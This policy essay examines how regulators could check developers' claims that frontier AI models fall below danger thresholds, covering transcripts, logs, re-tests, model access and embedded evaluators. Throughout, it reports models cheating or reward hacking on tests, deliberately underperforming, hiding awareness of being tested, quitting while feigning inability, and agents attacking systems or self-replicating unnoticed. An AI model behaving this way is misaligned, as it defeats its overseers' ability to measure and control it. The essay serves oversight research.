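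The federal government now relies on developers' promises. In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls these steps voluntary and says the document signalled that the government would not regulate for now. HR 9925, a bill with a testing requirement, was introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

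### The case for trusting first

California chose summaries partly because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models, and critics said it created new liability for harms caused by AI. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible replacement, whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish better practices. SB 1047 also included outside audits, which SB 53 dropped, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

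*Trust but Verify*, published by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, gives the fullest defence of this approach. It argues that governments face a dilemma over evidence. If they write detailed rules too soon, they may lock in methods that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, while making them disclose evidence that government bodies can verify. *Trust but Verify* traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

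The history of AI tests supports the first half of this argument. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2025, developers would now be reporting scores on a benchmark with faulty tasks and leaked answers. A token limit that was ample for one generation of models can be too low for the next. The Code avoids this problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" elicitation without specifying a scaffold or a budget, though this leaves more room for dispute about what qualifies as state of the art.

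However, a state could let a developer choose its own tests and still ask for the model version, token limit, number of attempts and transcripts. The original RAISE clause would have done something similar. So far, California has done much more to set up a system that trusts developers than to verify what they report. Singer, Bateman and colleagues themselves write that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that SB 53 should not be the last step.

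In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors will have to register from 2029, avoid conflicts of interest, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. In November the governor released recommendations that would go further, setting state safety standards and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If California adopts them, it would still have to decide whether testers must show the state their raw results.

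The table compares what each set of rules provides about a developer's tests.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What reaches the authority | Raw results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary, for signatories | conclusions, methods and all relevant results, by release or up to 15 business days later | at least five samples per test, more on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | binding on all covered developers | documents and information that the Commission requests | if requested and needed to assess compliance |
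| California SB 53 | in force | public summaries of assessments and results, confidential summaries on internal use | no routine duty |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | much the same as in California | no duty in the transparency and reporting sections |
| Illinois SB 315 | audits due from 2028 | a framework similar to California's | depends on the audits |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked in January 2025 | results of red-team tests | not specified |

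## Would raw results and logs let a regulator check a finding?

Raw results could show a regulator why a model failed a test, but not how it would have done under a better method that nobody tried. A developer could hand over several kinds of record, and each exposes different faults:

| Record | Contents | Faults it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level scores | the result of each attempt at each task | tasks that every model fails, or that strong models fail more often than weak ones | why an attempt failed |
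| Transcripts | everything the model read, wrote and did in an attempt | refusals, broken tools, correct answers marked wrong | attempts the developer left out |
| Evaluation logs | settings, model version, transcripts and scores for a whole run | small token budgets, the wrong checkpoint, crashes | other runs |
| Register of runs | a numbered list of all runs, including abandoned ones | dropped and repeated runs | runs the developer never registered |
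| Test plan filed in advance | tasks, settings, scoring rules and alarm level | rules that changed after the results came in | weaknesses in the plan itself |
| Replication package | tasks, scaffold and grading code | calculation errors, lucky or unlucky scores | anything the original method missed, since a rerun repeats it |

A reader can at least find clues to a better method in the transcripts. If a model keeps forgetting what it learned ten steps earlier, the reader may suspect that a scaffold with more memory would help, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. But somebody has to run the test again to find out.

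Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that developers should release logs with every new model, restricting access where necessary. They say better tests would not remove the need for logs, because even careful testers can't foresee every shortcut a model will find. The faults that testers have already found in their own work support this claim.

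### When reading transcripts changed the result

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

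The scoring had counted all these refusals as failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. It hadn't tested whether a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, and it didn't publish a corrected score. So a reader could tell from the transcripts that the score was unreliable, but not what the correct score was.

The same review found from token counts that two reasoning models had hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set every reasoning model to "high" reasoning effort. A system card could have truthfully reported the high setting without revealing this fault.

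Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's tasks that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% before it was corrected. Overly strict marking on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published research, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17% until that was corrected too.

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often. Language models then judged whether the answers should have counted as correct, without seeing the original marks, and the researchers checked each flagged task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 models rose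 from 20.8% to 40.0%. (The score estimates how often a model would succeed at a task five times in a row.)

The models hadn't changed. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks equals full credit on about 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks equals full credit on 10, so the models had earned almost nothing on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks with low scores, so they were more likely to find faults that made models look weak than faults that made them look strong. Their corrected scores may therefore overstate the models' ability, although another team had independently found many of the same problems.

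Reading transcripts can also lower an estimate of a model's capability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official τ-Bench scaffold contained examples from the test. The researchers discovered this only after finishing their runs, and dropped the results. A regulator should read successful attempts as well as failures, since a leaked answer can make a safe model look dangerous.

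Even a careful reader may not be able to get a single score from the transcripts. METR identified the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, but its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts.

### How many transcripts are enough?

If a fault spoils a share f of all attempts, the chance that n random transcripts include at least one spoiled attempt is

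1 − (1 − f)^n

For a fault that spoils 10% of attempts, this comes to 41% for five transcripts and 99.5% for fifty.

| Share of attempts spoiled | 5 transcripts | 50 transcripts | 300 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The EU's Code sets a minimum of five transcripts per test. Five would probably include one of the refusals that AISI found, but would more often than not miss a fault that spoils a tenth of the attempts. If none of the five shows a fault, the true rate of faults could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

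The reader also has to recognise a spoiled attempt. In one transcript that METR (2025) published, a model wrote that it had made extensive efforts but couldn't reach the required accuracy, so it couldn't continue. But it had used only about half of its tokens, and other models and people had completed the task. A regulator with only the transcript's text could easily have mistaken the model's decision to stop for inability.

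If a reader recognises only half of the attempts a fault has spoiled, a fault affecting 10% of attempts is as hard to find as one affecting 5% would be for a perfect reader. The reader then has a 92% chance of finding it in fifty transcripts, but only a 23% chance in five. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allow for missed faults when calculating how many clean transcripts are needed to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. They estimate about 75 if people read them and catch 80% of the faults, or about 120 if an AI tool reads them and catches half. A perfect reader would need 59.

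Random sampling is also a poor way to find some faults. If one task in ten has a broken tool, a regulator that reads one transcript from each task will see it. AISI first noticed refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts, but it needed data on all the transcripts, starting with their lengths, to find out how common they were. A regulator would learn more if it had basic data on every attempt, such as length, token use, errors and score, and the right to choose which transcripts to read in full.

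### Reading at scale

The volume of logs is a serious obstacle. Mohl and colleagues note that some tests use between 100 million and a billion tokens on each task. If the AI Office received results from 600 tests a year, as in the earlier estimate, reading 75 transcripts from each would mean reading 45,000 a year. The five reviewers in Mohl and colleagues' study graded about 1,500.

Reviewers therefore work in stages. AISI first read a selection of failed attempts by hand to learn what could go wrong. It then counted simple features, such as messages and tool calls, and searched for phrases that suggested a refusal. Finally, it had a language model label the messages in a small set of transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend turning each question into a written rule for the language model, then comparing the model's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to develop the rule.

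AI readers make many mistakes. Mohl and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for finding four kinds of fault, and used human judgements to estimate how well they did:

| Fault | GPT-5.4: faults found | GPT-5.4: flags that were right | Claude Sonnet 4.6: faults found | Claude Sonnet 4.6: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could see the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
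| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Model could pass by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Broken tools matter a great deal for a below-threshold finding, but most of the flags for them were false alarms. GPT-5.4 often flagged missing software as a fault, although CORE-Bench deliberately leaves models to install it themselves. The estimates for broken tools are also very uncertain because the human reviewers confirmed only ten cases. Counting a flag from either model raised the share of unclear answer formats found to 61% but also produced more false alarms. Mohl and colleagues did little to tune the detection tools, so better ones are probably possible.

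METR got better results in a set of 10,919 transcripts that it had collected to test such tools. The best AI readers caught 80 to 90% of the attempts in which a model cheated or deliberately underperformed, while wrongly flagging 5% of the good transcripts. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts were bad, such a reader would flag about 17 of them, along with 49 good ones. A person would then have to check 66 transcripts instead of 1,000, but would miss about three bad ones.

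A regulator shouldn't expect to do as well on real danger tests. METR produced most of its bad examples by telling a model to underperform, and the underperformance was often obvious. METR thinks some deliberate underperformance leaves no trace in a transcript. The AI readers relied heavily on the model's private reasoning to detect deliberate underperformance, so a regulator would need that reasoning too. OpenAI gave METR this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, which suggests that developers can share it.

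The reviewer's own choices can also affect the result. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long transcripts, warns that AI assistance adds "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that let an analyst reach different conclusions from the same data. A developer could lower the corrected score by wording its instructions so that the AI reader finds many cases of cheating and few broken tools. Its tool links every statement in a report to the passage it came from, so somebody else can check it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR used automatic flags only to choose which attempts people should read, because so many of the flags were wrong.

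Kirgis and colleagues respond to the objection that an AI used to read transcripts would itself need checking. They argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely teaches more than paying for extra runs. Their argument seems right for refusals and crashes, but it is less convincing for biology, where it may take a virologist to recognise that a model's plan would have worked.

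A regulator without such experts could hire outside reviewers and concentrate on findings close to a threshold. Reviewers can examine a single important test thoroughly. After an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a real software project during a test, AISI used automatic scanning and experts to review all 122 runs over the following hours and days.

### Dangerous and secret material

Transcripts can contain the same hazardous details, test questions and valuable scaffolds that developers leave out of public reports. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and letting only approved evaluators read the rest. METR published 7,179 of its 10,919 transcripts, which came from tasks that were already public, and withheld the others to protect its questions.

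These concerns justify keeping a transcript from the public, but they are a weak reason to withhold it from a regulator with secure premises. If the technical content is redacted, a reader can still see refusals, crashes, time limits and the number of attempts, but can't judge whether a DNA design deserved to fail. For that, the regulator needs experts with security clearance who can read the original, perhaps at the developer's office.

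### How could a developer show that nothing is missing?

A regulator could read every log it receives and still not know whether it has them all. It would help if the developer had to enter each run in a numbered register before starting it. If the register listed 18 runs and the developer handed over 17 logs, the regulator could ask for the missing one.

A test plan filed in advance would help with changes to the rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have set how to count cheating before anyone knew how much the choice mattered. The plan should allow changes that the developer records and explains, because testers often find a broken tool or a better prompt only after they start. But a developer can still run the test privately, see the score, and then file a plan to suit it.

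There seems to be little published work on how to run a register of danger tests or enforce advance plans for them. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public registry, but it would list known faults in benchmarks, not the runs a developer has made.

Cryptographic hashes could reveal later changes to the logs. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If the developer sent the regulator the hash of each log when the run ended, the regulator could later check that the log was the original. The hashes would reveal nothing about the logs' contents. A hash of the model's weights would similarly show whether the developer had tested the version it released, which would have cleared up the confusion over Mythos 5.1.

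Software for calculating hashes is simple and already exists, but neither hashes nor run numbers can reveal a run that the developer never declared. To find such a run, a regulator would have to account for how the developer used its computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips do. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust, then check whether the remaining unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

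This method was meant for large training runs, and danger tests use far less computing. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and can account for 99.9% of it, the remaining $1 million would pay for 100,000 runs of a hacking test at $10 each. Ruling out a secret test would therefore take far more complete compute records than ruling out a secret training run.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. It could confirm that the tested model matches the deployed one. They expected basic versions soon, but thought most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research. But they were mainly considering governments trying to deceive each other. A company may be easier to check if it faces fines and its employees can report it. They expected interviews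 and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims. For now, an employee who knows about an undeclared run is probably a better safeguard than any technical proof that the logs are complete.

### Making the developer defend its assumptions

A complete and honest set of logs still leaves the possibility that a stronger method would have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make the developer argue that this doesn't matter. A developer that relies on tests to claim that its model is safe would have to publish its assumptions, where that is safe, and defend each one before outside experts. For an existing model, there are three main assumptions:

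- the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm
- a model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task by some other route
- the testers drew out enough of the model's ability

They list seven more assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for a test to catch them. A developer also assumes this when it sets a safety margin.

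Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at a hacking test, and assumes that no likely attacker could do better. The logs show that the model completed more steps of the attack each time the token budget was raised, and was still improving when the test ended. The regulator can reject the finding without discovering a better method itself, because the developer hasn't supported its assumption.

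Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation when the danger is misuse. They see no current way to justify it when the model might cause harm on its own, because testers would have to bring out nearly everything the model can do, and the model might deliberately hold back.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that development of high-risk systems should stop unless experts judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly could halt much of the industry. A milder rule would treat a model as above the threshold whenever the developer couldn't defend its assumptions, and would require the safeguards that apply above that threshold. Anthropic's 2025 rule already worked roughly like this, except that Anthropic itself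 decided whether its defense was adequate.

If they were required to state their assumptions, developers and outside testers would have to write much more than they do now. Staufer and colleagues found that only 12 of the 20 evaluation reports they reviewed stated any assumptions, usually in general terms. A developer could respond to the requirement with standard phrases such as "we assume that our elicitation was adequate". To show that such an assumption was wrong, reviewers would then need the logs, or another team to try the test with a different method.

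## Would access to the model or to the company's own systems do more?

A regulator that can run the model itself can try the methods the developer left out. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds on 20% of a large set of hacking tasks. The regulator picks 50 of those tasks at random, runs the model on them and gets 20 successes, where it expected about 10. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of at least 20 successes would be

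Σ (k = 20 to 50) C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50 − k) ≈ 0.0009

or less than once in 1,000 re-tests. This assumes that the developer measured its 20% precisely. If it had also run only 50 tasks and solved 10, luck would produce a gap this large in the regulator's favour about once in 40 times, which is suspicious but much less damning.

After ruling out luck, the regulator still doesn't know who was wrong. The regulator may have used a better scaffold, a higher token limit or a helpful-only version, tested a later checkpoint, or marked answers more generously. The developer may have reported the lowest of several runs. The regulator can narrow down the causes by testing twice, first with the developer's exact settings and then with its own. If the first test gives about 10 successes and the second gives 20, the developer probably reported its result honestly but under-elicited the model. If the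 first test already gives 20, the reported score is wrong or describes a different model, and the regulator should ask for the logs.

Fifty tasks are too few to reveal smaller gaps. To show an improvement over a 20% success rate at the 5% significance level, the regulator would need at least 16 successes. If its method raised the true rate to 30%, it would get that many only 43% of the time. With 200 tasks, it would detect the difference more than 90% of the time. At the $10 or so that AISI paid for a long hacking run, 200 runs would cost about $2,000. Biology is harder to re-test. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 depended on experts and on teams working for 16 hours, so a regulator would have to recruit its own people and wait for them to do the work.

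If a regulator's re-test agrees with the developer's result, that agreement is only as reliable as the regulator's elicitation. If both use the same weak scaffold, both will get a low score, such as 20%, even if the model can do better. Outsiders can elicit more from a model than its developer does, as METR apparently did with a Claude model on part of RE-Bench, but they usually have less time and know the model less well.

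A small chance of a re-test may not deter a developer much. Suppose the regulator re-tests one finding in ten at random, and a developer reported a rate of 20% for a model whose true rate is 40%. A 50-task re-test would detect the gap about 90% of the time, so the developer's risk of detection is 9%. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. If the regulator could also prove a breach and imposed that maximum, the expected fine would be €54 million, about one day's turnover. The regulator would do better to focus its re-tests on findings close to a threshold, where developers gain most from a weak test.

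### Three levels of access

What outside testers can do depends on what the developer lets them touch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* combines access to the model, information about it and time into three levels:

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | query it before release, including checkpoints and a helpful-only version; read its reasoning; switch off safety classifiers | statements about elicitation and conflicting results | at least 20 business days |
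| AL2 | also fine-tune it on their own data, change how it selects words, and see the probability it gives each possible word | a detailed description of the methods | at least 20 business days |
| AL3 | also view and change its internal state, and fine-tune it towards a goal of their own design | full internal reports and transcripts | more than 20 business days |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release that depends on the result. It links these levels to the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate", so the link is the paper's own interpretation.

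AL1 would be enough to expose many of the ways a test can be too weak. Anyone who can query a helpful-only model for long enough can check whether more tokens, more attempts or a better scaffold would have raised the score. If the threat includes attackers who could steal the model and retrain it, testers also need to be able to fine-tune it, which AL2 allows.

Seeing word probabilities also helps testers find rare successes. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time. Fifty samples would contain no right answer 61% of the time (0.99^50), but a tester who can see the probabilities can read the 1% directly. This works best for short answers, because a hacking attempt can succeed in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

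Testers have often had far less time than AL1 allows. According to the paper, outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. Longer testing causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

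The paper considers AL2 clearly feasible for companies. It found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access (full access to a model's internal workings) on a model whose weights the developer keeps private, but it relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

### Why look inside the model?

Some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this "evaluation awareness" as the main reason to let outsiders see more than a model's answers. A model that recognised a danger test could deliberately fail it, and the failures might look ordinary even in complete logs.

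Apollo and OpenAI tested how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Testers who can only send prompts and read answers couldn't run this experiment. When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

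Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing an answer. It found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time and written awareness 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, as well as to raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer has a tool for suppressing this awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent.

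These results concern models' behavior rather than their capabilities. They don't show that any model scores lower on virology questions because it detects signs that it is being tested. Apollo argues for access only in relation to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and it is one of the evaluators that would get the access. For misuse thresholds such as CB-2, access to internals is for now mostly a precaution against a model that learns to underperform selectively.

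Apollo's proposal for equal access is useful more widely. Outside evaluators should get any form of access that a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For Mythos 5.1, this would have given outside evaluators the helpful-only snapshot that Anthropic used for several of its biology tests, and they could have checked whether it was as representative as Anthropic believed.

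### Europe's power to demand access

The EU can require access that developers elsewhere give voluntarily. The European Commission's *Article 92* page reproduces the part of the AI Act that lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office may do so in two situations:

- it wants to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient
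- it is investigating systemic risks across the EU, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel

The first route suits a doubtful below-threshold finding. The AI Office would ask for the logs, find that it can't tell from them whether the elicitation was adequate, and then test the model itself. The second route doesn't require it to ask for documents first, but applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Either way, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for its request for access, and set a deadline. Before the request, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests.

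Article 92 covers access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it. It may also include every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This goes beyond AL3, though the Commission can ask only for what is appropriate to the evaluation.

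The Commission can set minimum access speeds, which matter a great deal for elicitation because a developer could otherwise comply with the request and still make long runs impossible. For example, fifty runs of 50 million tokens each total 2.5 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one connection would take 289 days to process them, so the Commission would need more than ten connections running continuously to finish within 20 business days.

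The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's work, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators in general need privacy to protect their unpublished tests, just as developers need it to protect their models.

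If the Commission appoints independent experts to do the testing, the Regulation also requires it to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. These rules could create a shortage of experts, because the organisations with the most experience of testing leading models mostly gained it under agreements with the developers. Such an agreement doesn't automatically disqualify them, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for experience.

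In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A re-test that scored 40% instead of 20% wouldn't be enough by itself. The Commission would also have to argue, for example, that the developer had failed in its duty to evaluate the model properly.

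It's unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet. The Commission reportedly sent its first information requests in August 2026, and under the first route it can test a model only after finding the answers insufficient.

### Government testers who depend on an invitation

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that developers agree to share, but their access can still be deep. According to *Expanding External Access*, OpenAI and Anthropic have let both examine several versions of their safety classifiers and told them about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. AISI also publishes some results that a developer might not have published, such as the large difference between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

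However, a developer that shares a model voluntarily can decide which version to share, when and for how long. AISI can't insist on another three weeks if a score is still rising when its time runs out. In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems. The Act would put the government in a stronger position than CAISI has now, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

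### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment could find out why the developer stopped testing, whereas a re-test could show that five attempts were too few but not why the developer stopped there. To learn whether the developer feared a higher score, liked the low one or ran out of time, somebody would have to read its messages, see the abandoned runs and talk to the testers.

AI companies began trying such assessments in 2026. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, as part of METR's work, trying to work out how a malicious Claude could start running copies of itself unnoticed. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the two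 researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them, and they worked on its devices, which stayed in the building.

That summer OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another non-profit had two days on site, then four more after OpenAI invited them back twice. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The three investigators had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these analyses often lacked key details or were wrong and overconfident.

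In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators working inside the company the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The White House accord later that month added a looser pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November:

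- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) and of monitoring. They focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will look for problems during training.

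ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs.

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Staff outside an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat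 Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme doesn't meet the commitment.

### What the pilots would need to check a finding

These assessments cover monitoring, an incident, training or a model's tendency to misbehave, but not whether a model was really below a capability threshold. Apollo Research gives a good reason for this emphasis in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), where it argues that outsiders who test only the final checkpoint can't catch problems that arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. The Hugging Face attack was one such problem. But a company could monitor its agents perfectly and still underestimate how much its model would help someone build a weapon.

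Transluce's assessment comes closest. Starting in early December, Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing what its developer wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have access to selected non-public tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, safety case documents and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also run their own tests. Much the same access would let them check a finding that a model is below a danger threshold in biology or hacking.

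More than the subject of the evaluation would have to change. Evaluators would need to start before the developer made its judgement, or they would be reviewing a decision the developer already had reason to defend. They would need a list of every run, including abandoned ones, and would have to choose for themselves which transcripts to read. They would also need a helpful-only model and enough computing budget to continue any test whose score was still rising. For CB-2, some evaluators would have to be biologists with permission to read hazardous material.

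With that access, evaluators embedded at Anthropic could have tested part of the company's reasoning in November, when it placed Mythos 5.2, like its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2. No participant's report in the tests of Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The evaluators could have asked whether staff had suggested giving participants more time, why the company had or hadn't agreed, and what score would have changed its conclusion. If the answers had been unconvincing, the evaluators could have had the reports regraded or asked for another round of tests.

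The results would also have to reach someone with the power to act on them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce sends the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce doesn't mention a regulator. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be a serious problem for thresholds on automated AI research, because a model could cross one inside the company long before its release.

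### How independent are the evaluators?

A developer that can choose its evaluators may choose lenient ones, and evaluators who hope to return have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside evaluators before it named any. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who will work in its offices, but Transluce says the company screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

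Financial ties create another conflict of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, and losing one client would hurt a large company less than a small non-profit. But readers would have less reason to trust its agreement that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic accepts that the standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits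 that would cover their own costs.

Publication terms have improved within a few months. After the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it. Under the November agreements, Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal.

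This right matters a lot for below-threshold findings. If OpenAI refused to let evaluators raise the token limit on a hacking test, readers who knew about the refusal could treat the score as a minimum, but readers who didn't might take the evaluators' presence as proof that the test was thorough.

Apollo's agreement has a weaker provision on what employees tell its team. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information from those discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. An employee's account of why the company stopped a test early would often be hard to establish independently.

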